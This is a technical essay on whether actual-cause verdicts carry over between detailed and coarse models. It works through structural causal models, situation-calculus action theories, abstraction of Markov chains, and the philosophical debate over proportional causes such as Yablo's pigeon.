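Other accounts of actual causation produce similar mismatches. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) measures the strength of causal links in bits and applies the measure to a simulated agent. At the macro level, the combined state of the agent's two motors has an irreducible cause with a strength of 0.35 bits, but it has no such cause at the micro level.

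### From a low-level cause up to its cell

In the other direction, suppose that a set of events within the cell of Y is an actual cause of φ_L in the low-level model, and that it has a witness that, outside that cell, holds only whole cells fixed. Then Y = y, where y is the actual value of Y, is an actual cause of φ in the high-level model.

To prove this, let v′ be the low-level state that the witness produces. If we set the entire cell of Y to its content in v′ and hold the other cells as before, the result is again v′, because each newly set variable already had that value. This intervention sets whole cells, so the high-level model must match it. Setting Y to some value y′ and holding the other variables at their actual values therefore gives the summary of v′, which violates φ. If y′ were equal to y, the high-level intervention would only hold variables at their actual values, and φ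 would still be true. So y′ differs from y, and Y = y satisfies AC2. AC3 holds automatically for a single event.

The proof shows that the witness can include any variables in Y's own cell. The witness can also include part of another cell, as long as that cell's content in v′ has the same summary as its actual content. For instance, it can include one vote in another group if the group's total in v′ equals its actual total. We can then set the whole group to its content in v′, which translates into holding the group total at its actual value.

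If the low-level cause spans several cells, the same reasoning shows that the corresponding high-level events jointly satisfy AC2. Some subset of these events is then a high-level cause, but again it may leave out some of the cells.

The upward argument can fail if the witness holds a dropped variable fixed, or if it holds part of another cell fixed and lets the rest change that cell's summary.

### Witnesses that hold a dropped variable

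Suzy's throw is no longer a cause on its own because we dropped BH. Dropping only SH would not have changed the verdicts. In a model with ST, BT, BH and BS, we can still hold BH at 0, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not part of one. If we instead drop BH and keep SH, the bottle shatters whenever SH or BT is 1, and the two throws are again jointly a cause.

The difference comes from how the two hit variables connect to the others. SH depends only on Suzy's throw, and her throw affects other variables only through SH. In general, suppose a dropped variable D depends on a single internal variable A, A affects other variables only through D, and the effect does not mention A. A witness that holds D fixed can then hold A fixed instead, because D's equation gives D its actual value and everything downstream stays the same. If A is one of the candidate events, holding D fixed cuts A off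 from the effect, so AC3 would have excluded A. BH does not meet the condition because it depends on both throws.

If no directed path leads from a variable to the effect, deleting that variable's event from a candidate cause also does not change whether the candidate is a weak cause, as *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) proves. A weak cause satisfies AC1 and AC2 but may not be minimal.

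Adding a variable on an existing path may not always be harmless. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* draws the intuition that it is from the bottle example, where adding variables for the hits creates a third path to the shattering, from Suzy's throw through her hit to Billy's hit.

But adding a variable can change a verdict without adding a path. Suppose an operator opens an inlet valve, and a sensor on the valve opens an emergency drain, so the tank does not overflow. The tank would overflow only if the valve were open and the drain shut. In a model with the valve, the drain and the overflow, opening the valve is not a cause of the tank's not overflowing, because with the valve closed it cannot overflow. Now add a variable for the flow through the valve, and let the overflow depend on that flow and the drain. If we hold the flow at its actual value and set the valve to closed, the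 drain stays shut while liquid pours in, and the tank overflows. In this model, opening the valve is therefore a cause of the tank's not overflowing.

The paths are the same as before, except that one has an extra step. The verdict changes under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions, so the intuition cannot be a general rule. The flow variable fails the condition on D above because the valve also affects the drain.

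Few people would accept the detailed model's verdict here. Its witness has liquid flowing through a closed valve, and a definition that ranks situations by how normal they are could exclude that witness. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* points out that adding a variable commits the modeler to being able to intervene on it. If nothing could make liquid flow through a closed valve, the flow arguably should not be a separate variable.

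### Witnesses that hold part of another cell

Merging variables can remove a cause even when the merged variable keeps all the information. Suppose we combine the two hit variables into one variable with four values, one for each combination of hits. Its actual value is "Suzy's rock hits, Billy's does not". If we hold it at that value, the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws. If we leave it free and stop Suzy from throwing, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. Her throw is therefore no longer a cause by itself. It is a cause in the detailed model because we can hold Billy's hit variable, BH, fixed while Suzy's changes, which the merged variable doesn't allow.

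The merged model is a legitimate abstraction. It also meets the condition that *Neural Causal Abstractions* places on groupings, that no variable outside a cell may be both an effect of one member of the cell and a cause of another. Its only shortcoming is that it cannot express the intervention on just one variable of the pair.

In a railway example by the philosopher Ned Hall, the coarse model arguably gives the better verdict. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Halpern compares a coarse model, in which a single variable records which track the train takes, with a detailed model, which has one variable for "the train took the left track" and another for "the train took the right track". Flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival in the detailed model but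 not in the coarse one. In the detailed model, we can hold the left-track variable at "no" and undo the flip, which leaves the train on neither track, so it does not arrive. The coarse model cannot represent this situation because its variable has no value for a train on neither track. Halpern points out that this situation is less normal than the actual one, so if we take normality into account, the flip is not a cause in the detailed model either.

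So we can't tell which model to correct just from a disagreement between two levels. In the bottle case, most people agree with the detailed model because Billy's rock missed. In the railway case, the detailed model yields a cause only if we imagine a train that disappears.

### Why the 2005 definition breaks the downward argument

Under the 2005 definition, even a single high-level event can be a cause without a corresponding cause in the detailed model. In the model with only the throws, Billy's throw is a cause by itself because the shattering would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. His throw is not a cause in the detailed model, and no other variable there is grouped with it, so no other event can serve as its counterpart.

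AC2(a) carries over from the coarse model to the detailed one, since setting both throws to "no" leaves the bottle whole in either. AC2(b) fails in the detailed model. It requires that the bottle still shatter when Billy throws and we set any subset of W to its hypothetical values and any subset of Z to its actual values. With Suzy's throw as the only member of W, this means four interventions in the coarse model, and the bottle shatters in all of them. In the detailed model, Z also contains the hit variables, so there are sixteen interventions, and the bottle shatters in fifteen. In the other, Suzy does not throw, Billy does, we hold BH at its actual value of 0, and we leave SH and BS to their equations. Neither rock hits, so the bottle stays whole.

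No other choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. If BH is in W, Billy's throw has no effect on the bottle once we set W, so AC2(a) and AC2(b) cannot both hold. If BH is in Z, AC2(a) requires W to prevent Suzy's hit, and resetting BH to 0 then leaves the bottle whole, which violates AC2(b).

AC2(a) needs only one intervention, and the abstraction guarantees that the models agree on it. AC2(b) covers a family of interventions, which grows when we add variables. The added interventions act on dropped variables or on parts of cells, where the abstraction does not require the models to agree. The modified definition avoids this problem because it has no clause like AC2(b).

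The upward argument still works under the 2005 definition if W consists of whole cells outside the candidate's own. Each intervention that AC2(b) requires us to check in the high-level model then corresponds to a whole-cell intervention in the low-level model. The low-level AC2(b) check already includes that intervention, and the two models agree on its result.

### Counting causes in a unanimous vote

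The election shows that merging variables can change the number of causes and their degree of responsibility, even when no verdict is lost. Suppose that all 99 voters vote in favor and would have done so whichever advertisements ran. The proposition needs 50 votes to pass, so it loses only if at least 50 voters vote against it. Holding the other votes at their actual values doesn't change this. The causes among the votes are therefore exactly the sets of 50 voters, of which there are about 5.04 × 10²⁸.

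In the high-level model, each of the three groups has a total of 33 votes. The proposition still wins with 66 votes if one total is set to 0, but loses with 33 if two are. So there are only three causes, one for each pair of groups.

At both levels, everyone is part of a cause. A pair of groups has 66 votes, and any 50 of them form a counterpart to the pair. Each group has only 33 members, so at least 17 of the 50 votes come from each. Both parts of the high-level cause therefore have a counterpart, unlike Billy's throw.

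The degrees of responsibility, however, differ. A single vote becomes decisive only after 49 other voters switch sides, so its degree is 1/50. A group total becomes decisive only after one other total changes, so its degree is 1/2. The degree depends on how the voters are grouped. If they form equal groups of size s, each cause contains 50/s groups, rounded up.

| Voters per group | Number of groups | Groups in each cause | Number of causes | Degree of responsibility of a group |
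|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50 | about 5.04 × 10²⁸ | 1/50 |
| 3 | 33 | 17 | 1,166,803,110 | 1/17 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 | 126 | 1/5 |
| 33 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can't get a group's degree by adding up its members' degrees, either. If 33 voters each have a degree of 1/50, their degrees add up to 0.66, but the group's degree is 0.5. The measure counts how many variables have to change and ignores how far each one changes, so moving 33 votes counts as one change in the coarse model and 33 in the detailed one.

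A degree of 1 carries up from a voter to the voter's group when that single vote decides the result without our holding anything fixed. If the proposition wins 50–49 and the group totals are 33, 17 and 0, each of the 50 supporters has a degree of 1, and so do the first two groups. A group's degree of 1 need not carry down to its members. In the last row of the table, the single group has a degree of 1, while each member has 1/50.

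A yes-or-no verdict can also disappear when the groups differ in size. Suppose the 99 voters live in two districts, one with 60 voters and the other with 39, and the vote is again unanimous. In the high-level model, the larger district's total is a cause by itself, because setting it to 0 leaves only 39 votes. The smaller district's total is not a cause, because 60 votes remain without it. It is not part of a cause either, because any set containing both totals includes the larger district's total, which is already a cause by itself.

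In the low-level model, every voter in the smaller district is part of a cause, such as the set of all 39 of them and 11 voters from the larger district. This verdict does not carry over to the high-level model because the low-level cause spans two cells, and the larger district alone already satisfies AC2. The failure occurs even though no variable is dropped and the witness holds nothing fixed.

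The smaller district's total is a cause under the 2005 definition because, if we set the larger district's total to 30, the proposition wins with the smaller district's 39 votes and loses without them. One other total has to change before the outcome depends on the smaller district's, so the smaller district's degree of responsibility is 1/2, while the larger district's is 1.

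## Proven transfer results for action programs and stochastic systems

Researchers have published transfer theorems for two kinds of model other than structural causal models: action theories, and systems that move between states, possibly by chance. In the tank example, the verdict changed between levels because a witness held fixed a variable that the coarse model lacked. The definition of a cause in the action theories considers only what actually happened, so it needs no witness. The methods for state-based systems hold facts fixed, but they do not allow the abstraction to hide those facts.

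### Causes in a history of actions

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing actions and their effects. A situation is a history made up of an initial situation and the actions that followed it. A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to the next, such as a robot's location. An action theory specifies when each action is possible, how it changes the fluents, and what holds initially. If the theory leaves some initial facts open, several complete descriptions of the world fit it, and each is called a completion of the theory.

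Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski (2022), in *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, build on a definition that Batusov and Soutchanski proposed in 2018. In a history where the effect is false at the start and true at the end, the primary cause is the action that made the effect true for good. Some condition had to hold just before that action for it to be possible and to bring about the effect. The action that made this condition true for good is an indirect cause, and repeating the step gives a chain of indirect causes.

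In their example, a rescue robot called Rob updates its software, drives to location L1 and removes rubble there. The effect is that some location is clear of rubble, and its primary cause is removing the rubble. Driving to L1 is an indirect cause because Rob can remove rubble only at its own location. The software update is not a cause because neither of the other actions depended on it.

Suppose somebody opens valve 1 of the tank and then valve 2, and the spill starts as soon as one valve is open. Opening valve 1, not valve 2, is the cause because it happened first, whether or not the theory has a fluent for the flow through the second pipe. If the tank fills gradually, the theory also has to describe continuous change. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) extends the notion of primary cause to such cases.

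### Programs that carry out actions

A high-level action usually takes several low-level steps. Banihashemi and colleagues connect the two levels with a refinement mapping, which assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fluent. For example, the mapping assigns Rob's high-level action "rescue" the program "evacuate people or remove rubble", which leaves the choice open. It translates the high-level fluent "Rob has aided in the rescue" into "Rob has cleared or evacuated the location".

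Because a program can run in several ways, Banihashemi and colleagues call it a weak potential cause if it is a cause in at least one execution, and a strong potential cause if every execution brings about the effect. Buying a lottery ticket, viewed as a program with many possible outcomes, is a weak potential cause of winning. The rescue program is a weak potential cause of the location being cleared, since it might evacuate people instead, but a strong potential cause of the location being cleared or evacuated. A program can be a primary cause only if the effect is false when the program starts and true in every situation from the program's end to the end of the history.

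A high-level situation and a low-level situation match if each high-level fluent has the same value as its low-level translation, and if each high-level action is possible exactly when its low-level program can finish, with both leading to situations that also match. A high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every completion of the low-level theory has a matching completion of the high-level theory, and a complete abstraction if every completion of the high-level theory has a matching completion of the low-level theory.

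Soundness ensures that whatever follows from the high-level theory also holds in the low-level one. If the low-level theory leaves open whether Rob has cleared L1, a high-level theory in which Rob has not aided there is not sound. Completeness ensures that the high-level theory settles every high-level question that the low-level theory settles. If the low-level theory specifies that Rob has neither cleared nor evacuated L1, a high-level theory that leaves open whether he has aided there is not complete.

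Banihashemi and colleagues state four transfer theorems, with sketches of the proofs.

| Theorem | Kind of abstraction | Direction | Kind of cause | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Sound | High to low | Primary | Every low-level action belongs to some program; effects do not flicker |
| 16 | Sound | High to low | Indirect | As for 15, and complete initial information in the low-level theory |
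| 18 | Complete | Low to high | Primary | None |
| 19 | Complete | Low to high | Indirect | Complete initial information in the low-level theory |

Theorem 15 shows that the program implementing the high-level primary cause is the only primary cause of the translated effect. In the high-level history, Rob updates its software, drives to L1 and performs a rescue. The rescue is the primary cause of Rob having aided some location, so the rescue program is the primary cause of some location being cleared or evacuated. Because this cause is unique, the verdicts that driving and updating are not primary causes also carry over to the low level. This result is stronger than the one for structural causal models, which shows only that some counterpart exists within the cell.

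The theorem requires every low-level action to belong to some program, so the high-level theory can merge low-level actions but cannot ignore any of them. For example, the theorem would not apply if Rob could also write an entry in a log and no high-level action included this.

Banihashemi and colleagues point out that soundness also places a strong requirement on the programs themselves, because all executions of a program sequence must leave the high-level fluents with the same values. For example, if a program for "carry the bucket" only sometimes spills water, no sound high-level theory can contain both this action and the fluent "there is water on the floor". *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) uses a version of the situation calculus in which an action's outcome can vary.

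### Effects that flicker

Banihashemi and colleagues use an example to show why an effect must not be temporarily undone at the low level. In the high-level history, action α brings about the effect and action β leaves it in place, so α is the primary cause. At the low level, a single action a carries out α, and two steps, b₁ and b₂, carry out β. Action a brings about the effect, b₁ undoes it, and b₂ restores it for good, so b₂ is the cause in the low-level history.

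Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that the program for β is the primary cause at the low level. But their definition of a program as a cause requires the effect to be false when the program starts, and a has already made it true by then. The program for α is not a cause either, because the effect did not last. So on the strict reading, no program is a primary cause. Theorem 18 needs this reading, since it does not assume that effects never flicker. If the program for β were the low-level cause, the theorem would imply that β is the high-level cause, but the high-level cause is α.

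Flicker is not a problem in the upward direction. If the effect holds in every low-level situation after a program ends, it also holds at the end of each later program, and the high-level theory represents only those situations. In the downward direction, the high-level theory guarantees the effect only at the ends of programs, so the effect might not hold in between.

Banihashemi and colleagues therefore add a non-transiency condition. If a low-level fluent that occurs in the translation of a high-level one has the same truth value before and after a program runs, it must keep that value throughout.

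This condition is too weak when the translation contains an "or". Suppose a tank has a main drain and a backup drain, both initially closed, and the high-level fluent "a drain is open" translates into "the main drain is open or the backup drain is open". An operator opens the main drain and then switches drains by closing the main drain and then opening the backup. In the high-level theory, opening the main drain is the primary cause of a drain being open. At the low level, both drains are briefly closed during the switch. The condition allows this because neither drain is open both before and after the switch. But the effect of opening the main drain did not last, so that action is not a primary cause at the low level, contrary to Theorem 15.

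Applying the condition to the whole translated effect repairs the theorem. The effect is false when the program of the high-level cause starts, true when it ends, and true at the end of every later program. By the stronger condition, the effect is also true in all the situations in between, so this program is a primary cause. No other program is a primary cause, because the effect is false when each earlier program ends and already true when each later program starts.

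### Indirect causes

Theorems 16 and 19 extend the chain of causes one link at a time. When a high-level action and its program are both causes, the theorems concern the earlier action that made the high-level action possible. For Rob, driving to L1 is an indirect cause at both levels.

The two drains also provide a counterexample to these theorems if the switch is a single low-level action. The operator opens the main drain, switches drains, and empties the tank. The program for emptying the tank is "empty it through the main drain, if that is open, or through the backup drain, if that is open". At the high level, emptying the tank requires only that a drain be open, which has been true since the operator opened the main drain, so that action is the indirect cause rather than the switch. At the low level, the operator can empty the tank only through the backup drain, which the switch opened,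 so the switch is the indirect cause instead.

All the assumptions of both theorems hold because every program takes a single step and nothing can flicker. The proof sketch for Theorem 16 treats the condition that enabled the low-level execution as a translation of the high-level condition, but the low-level condition can be more specific, as "the backup drain is open" is more specific than "a drain is open". This problem does not arise if all executions of a program are possible and successful under the same conditions. Rob's rescue program meets this requirement because evacuating people and removing rubble both require only that Rob be at L1.

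Banihashemi and colleagues take the abstraction as given. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) gives a method for computing a high-level theory from the low-level theory for a restricted class of refinement mappings.

### Refining the model until a cause appears

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, by Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, uses abstraction to speed up the search for causes. The low-level model is a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. In their running example, a car in a valley tries to reach the top of a hill. Each state records the car's position, velocity and acceleration, and the effect is that the car stops before reaching position 0.6.

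They adapt a probabilistic definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn. A candidate state is a cause of the failure if the probability of failing by way of that state is greater than the probability of failing without passing through it. From the start, the car moves with probability 0.5 to state s₁, where its position is 0.3, its velocity is 0.01 and it is accelerating forward. Otherwise, it moves to s₂, where its position is 0.4, its velocity is 0.03 and it is not accelerating. Two routes lead from s₁ to failure, so the probability of failing by way of s₁ is

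0.5 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.345.

The probability of failing without passing through s₁ is 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15, so s₁ is a cause.

The abstraction groups the states by whether the velocity is at least 0.03 and whether the position is at least 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. This gives six abstract states, one of which merges s₁ with two other states. The three merged states have probabilities of failure ranging from 0.2 to 0.9, so the abstract model doesn't determine which probabilities apply. The method uses the ones least favorable to the candidate. For the merged state, it compares the lowest probability of failing by way of that state, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, with the highest probability of failing without it, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Since 0.1 is not greater than 0.15, the merged state fails the test. The only other candidate also fails, with 0.15 against 0.45.

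The method then splits the merged state into its three members and searches again. With s₁ alone, the figures are 0.345 and 0.15, as in the original system, and the search succeeds.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause the method finds in an abstract model is a cause in the detailed system. The true probabilities lie between the abstract minimum and maximum, so if the minimum with the candidate exceeds the maximum without it, the true probability is also higher with the candidate. Otherwise, the true probabilities could be in either order. A failed search therefore rules out a cause only once refinement has reached the detailed system. In the car example, the successful candidate is a single low-level state, so no cause is ever found in the six-state model itself.

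The 2024 method by Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, for transition systems without probabilities, has the same one-way guarantee. It uses two abstract models. The first permits only behavior the system has, so any run in it also exists in the system. The second permits all of the system's behavior and possibly more, so a claim that holds for all its runs holds for every run of the system.

The numbers in the car example combine how often the car reaches a state with how dangerous the state is. Suppose a car reaches a certain state with probability 0.1 and always fails from there, while on its usual route, which it takes with probability 0.9, it fails one time in five. It then fails by way of the rare state with probability 0.1 and without it with probability 0.18, so by this comparison the rare state is not a cause. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Probabilistic Causes for Reachability in Markov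 Decision Processes* (Oura, Fainekos and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a state as a cause if visiting it raises the probability of the outcome. The rare state is a cause in this sense because visiting it raises the probability of failure from 0.28 to 1.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues' formal condition, as printed, also differs from their example. It uses the probability of reaching the candidate state while failure is still possible, which is 0.5 for s₁. Read literally, the condition would count s₁ as a cause even if the car almost never failed after reaching it.

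### Facts that the test holds fixed

Like Halpern's definition, the probabilistic one can hold some facts at their actual values, by requiring the actual and alternative courses of events to agree on a set W of contingency variables. Since the two courses may take different numbers of steps, they only need to have the same sequence of values for W, ignoring repetitions. For example, a valve that is open for two steps and then closed matches one that is open for one step and then closed. In the car example, W is empty.

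Rafieioskouei and colleagues describe two ways to combine this requirement with abstraction. The first is to divide the Markov chain beforehand into parts in which every path has the same sequence of values for W, and to search each part separately. The number of paths can grow exponentially if branches of the chain rejoin, but it stays manageable if the chain is shaped like a tree. The second is to allow only abstractions that preserve the values of W and their changes. Rafieioskouei and colleagues write that they could not prove the method correct without such a restriction.

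The second option rules out the kind of abstraction that changed the verdict on valve 2. If W includes the flow through the second pipe, the abstract model has to track that flow, and the manager's model does not. Preserving W is feasible because the researchers choose it in advance. Under Halpern's definition, a witness can hold any set of variables fixed, so an abstraction that was safe for every witness might have to preserve nearly all the detail.

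### Run times and the causes found

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a simulated lunar lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The simulators are deterministic, so they added noise and generated the transition probabilities at random. The tests therefore measure the speed of the search, not how often the real systems would fail. The table gives average times in seconds over ten runs for some of their cases. One refinement rule splits the abstract state with the most possible choices, and the other splits the one with the widest range of failure probabilities.

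| System | States | Direct search | Refinement by most choices | Refinement by widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 192 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| F-16, reaching an altitude | 403 | 13.19 | 39.63 | 6.15 |
| Lunar lander | 9,282 | 51.36 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 13,842 | 9,582.02 | 634.01 | 396.12 |
| Mountain car | 27,547 | 18.37 | 1.21 | 1.22 |

In the slowest case, refinement cut the search from about 2 hours and 40 minutes to under 7 minutes. For small systems, building the abstract model can take longer than searching directly, and a poor refinement rule can make the search three times slower. If the initial questions used to group the states merge those in which the effect holds with those in which it does not, the abstract model cannot represent the effect properly.

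The method finds causes that are not in human terms. In one F-16 scenario, the aircraft starts at 1,000 feet and should climb to about 1,400 feet. The method identifies five readings as a cause of failure: altitude 1,293, airspeed 610, angle of attack −1.1, pitch angle 13 and G-force −1.4. From this state, the aircraft always violates the G-force limit. The researchers' own interpretation is that the aircraft climbed too quickly, so the elevator corrected strongly and caused a negative G-force. This explanation is incomplete, because an alternative state at a higher altitude, 1,349 feet, led to a safe flight.

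### What a coarse verdict guarantees

The table compares what we can infer about the low-level model from a verdict in the high-level one. For the action theories, it covers only primary causes, assumes that the programs bring about the effect, and uses the strengthened version of the non-transiency condition.

| Method | If the coarse model gives a cause | If the coarse model gives a non-cause |
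|---|---|---|
| Sound abstraction of an action theory | Its program is the primary cause | Its program is not the primary cause |
| Complete abstraction of an action theory | No guarantee | Its program is not the primary cause |
| Abstraction with refinement | It is a cause in the detailed system | No conclusion |

The action theories can support negative verdicts because at most one program in a history can be the primary cause. In a Markov chain, more than one state can pass the test for being a cause, and merging states can hide one that would pass.

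Another approach is to find the causes first and then build the abstraction from them. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, do this for systems where an agent chooses actions with uncertain results. In one example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The taxi has 93 possible states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid. They look for minimal sets of conditions on the state variables that guarantee an effect, such as a high risk of an empty battery, and then merge states that satisfy the same sets. For several standard benchmarks, the resulting small models were good enough to compute near-optimal policies for the original system. The method currently has to analyze the whole system before simplifying it.

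A cause in this sense is a condition that guarantees the effect and contains no smaller condition that does. Dropping a variable cannot change a verdict about the remaining variables if the same combinations of their values are possible in both models, because whether a condition guarantees the effect depends only on those combinations. An open valve 2 guarantees a spill in both the manager's model and the software's, so it is a cause in both. But the definition does not take into account which mechanism produced the effect. Billy's throw guarantees that the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws, so it is a cause in both models of the bottle, even though his rock missed.

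## General events and the specific events that realize them

An abstraction can merge values of a single variable without grouping or dropping any variables. "Red" merges scarlet, crimson and every other shade of red, so when a target is scarlet, a general event (the target is red) and a specific event that realizes it (the target is scarlet) happen together. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to James Woodward's *Proportionality* (Brains Blog, 2021), Yablo holds that it is at least better to say that the red color caused the peck than that the scarlet color did, and that in this case only the claim about red is true.

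If Yablo is right, an actual-cause verdict about a general event need not hold for the specific event that realized it, even when the two models agree on every intervention.

### Yablo's requirement

Yablo requires causes to be proportional to their effects, meaning that nothing less would have been enough and nothing more was needed. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states this in terms of parts and screening off. Being red is part of being scarlet, in the way that one conjunct is part of a conjunction. An event x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. An event c is a cause only if no part of c screens c off from the effect, and c screens off everything that it is part of.

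Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet is not a cause. Having some color is part of being red, but it does not screen off red, because Sophie would not have pecked at a colored target that was not red.

Suppose a pigeon pecks only at crimson and sees a crimson target. Had the target been another shade of red, she would not have pecked, so red does not screen off crimson and is not a cause. Yablo still thinks nobody would conclude that the target's redness made no causal difference. On his view, an event can make a causal difference to an effect without being its cause.

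An event has to pass these comparisons only with its own parts and with the events it is part of. If it had to pass them with every other candidate, a later step in a causal chain could disqualify an earlier one. For example, had Suzy's rock hit the bottle without her throwing it, the bottle would still have shattered, so the hit would screen off the throw. Yablo also gives a rough estimate for candidates that occur together. He treats each question of screening off as a fair coin toss, so a candidate survives one rival with probability 1/4. With n candidates, the chance that none survives is

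(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ,

which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. The coin tosses are only an illustration, but they show how much the requirement depends on which events we compare.

### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reach Yablo's verdict on the pigeon without his notion of parts. They are answering the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if a brain state is sufficient for an action, the mental state that it realizes cannot also be a cause of the action. Applied to Sophie, their argument has four premises:

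1. A cause makes a difference to its effect. F causes G only if (i) G would be present if F were present, and (ii) G would be absent if F were absent.
2. The target's being red makes a difference. Sophie would peck if the target were red and would not peck if it were not.
3. If the target had not been scarlet, it would have been some other shade of red.
4. The effect is insensitive to how the cause is realized. Sophie would also have pecked at that other shade.

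Premises 3 and 4 imply that Sophie would have pecked even if the target had not been scarlet. Scarlet therefore fails condition (ii) and is not a cause, while red passes both conditions.

List and Menzies evaluate the two conditions in the situations closest to the actual one. They allow other situations to count as equally close, so condition (i) can fail even if F and G both happened. This excludes causes that are too general. In one of their examples, a patient recovers after taking 150 mg of a drug that cures the illness at any dose of at least 150 mg. Taking more than 50 mg fails condition (i), because 100 mg would not have cured the patient. Taking exactly 150 mg fails condition (ii), because 200 mg would also have cured the patient. Taking at least 150 mg satisfies both conditions.

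List and Menzies take their main example from research by Richard Andersen and colleagues on monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. A program predicted the monkeys' reaches with 67.5% accuracy from the average firing rates of recorded neurons. Many different firing sequences have the same average, so an intention to reach for a given target has many possible realizers. List and Menzies argue that if the actual sequence had not occurred, another realizer of the same intention would have, and the monkey would have made the same reach. They conclude that the intention, not the particular firing sequence, caused the reach. But predicting reaches does not test this counterfactual, and 67.5% accuracy does not rule out that the exact sequence affects the reach.

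List and Menzies also prove that a general event M and its realizer N are both difference-makers for an effect exactly when the effect is present in all the closest situations with M, absent in all the closest situations without M, and absent in all the closest situations without N that still have M. If M is a cause but the last condition fails, N is not a cause. Whether a realizer is also a cause therefore depends on the facts of each system.

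Kim would reply that to cause something is to produce it, which takes more than making a difference to it. List and Menzies object that nobody in this debate has given a clear account of production. If production only means being reliably sufficient for an effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant.

Their test is not a complete alternative to Halpern's, because they set aside cases with a backup cause, such as Billy's throw.

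### Crimson or cyan

To compare this with the 2015 definition, let S be the target's color (scarlet, crimson, cyan or navy), and let P be 1 if Sophie pecks. In the low-level model, external factors set S, and P = 1 exactly when S is scarlet or crimson. The high-level model has a variable R, which is 1 if the target is red, and the equation P = R. It is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model, and the two agree on every intervention.

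In the context where the target is scarlet, setting S to cyan prevents the peck, so S = scarlet is a cause. Setting R to 0 also prevents the peck, so R = 1 is a cause in the high-level model. The verdict on R = 1 carries down to S = scarlet, as the downward argument guarantees.

The definitions give different verdicts on scarlet because the 2015 definition requires only one alternative that removes the effect, while List and Menzies require the effect to be absent in all the closest alternatives. Under the 2015 definition, that one alternative can be any value in the variable's range. The table shows the verdict on scarlet under each test for different sets of alternatives.

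| Alternatives to scarlet that count | 2015 definition | List and Menzies |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson only | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Crimson and cyan | Cause | Not a cause |
| Cyan only | Cause | Cause |

Both sides can agree that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, and that its being scarlet rather than crimson made no difference. They disagree about what to compare scarlet with when nobody has stated a contrast.

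The last row can occur even though Sophie pecks at every shade of red. If the experimenter owns only scarlet and cyan tiles, she would have shown the cyan one had she not shown the scarlet one. Under List and Menzies' test, both red and scarlet are then causes. The verdict on scarlet therefore depends on the experimenter's supply of tiles, even when Sophie stays the same.

List and Menzies acknowledge that they rely on the closest alternatives being other shades of red. They defend this by arguing that ordinary speakers expect a causal claim to stay true under small changes in circumstances. They say the main outstanding issue is which changes to consider, and suggest that the answer depends on the context and the scientific discipline.

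Red, however, meets both of List and Menzies' conditions whichever alternatives are closest, because Sophie pecks at every red target and at no other. The same is true of any two-valued high-level variable that determines the effect by itself in a constructive abstraction.

If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, however, "red" is not a suitable variable for predicting her pecks. Two red targets can have different effects, just as two diets that raised total cholesterol equally had different effects. Statistics has a similar requirement, the stable unit treatment value assumption, which among other things excludes hidden versions of a treatment that have different effects. Ibeling and Icard (2023) remark in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* that we can understand this assumption as a condition on good variable abstractions.

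### Red as a disjunction of shades

In the low-level model, "the target is red" becomes the disjunction S = scarlet ∨ S = crimson. Under the 2015 definition, a disjunction cannot be a cause, so the only available counterpart of R = 1 is the more specific event S = scarlet. For other concepts, the disjunction could be much longer. Yablo cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a roof. Quine thought no manageable anatomical description could capture the range of bodily states that would count as this desire.

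Testing a disjunction as a cause is difficult because there is no single way to set a color to "not red". Halpern and Pass note that an existing rule for disjunctive interventions has a consequence that most authors reject. Their own definition works with any account of counterfactuals, including the usual one in philosophy, which looks at the closest possible states. It also takes a set C of permitted statements as a parameter. A statement φ is a cause of ψ with respect to C if:

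- AC1′: φ and ψ are both true.
- AC2′: some true statement τ in C is such that, if φ were false and τ still held, ψ would be false.
- AC3′: no weaker statement in C also satisfies AC2′. A weaker statement is one that φ implies but that does not imply φ.

The statement τ has the same role as the variables that a witness holds fixed. It must be compatible with φ being false, because otherwise AC2′ would hold trivially in the closest-state account. If nothing needs to be fixed, τ can be empty.

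Halpern and Pass do not discuss the pigeon, but we can work out her case. Suppose crimson is the closest alternative to scarlet, and cyan and navy are equally far from scarlet. The verdicts then depend on what C contains.

| Candidate cause | C has only single events and their conjunctions | C also has disjunctions of scarlet with one other color | C has every statement about the color |
|---|---|---|---|
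| Scarlet | No | No | No |
| Red | Yes | Yes | No |
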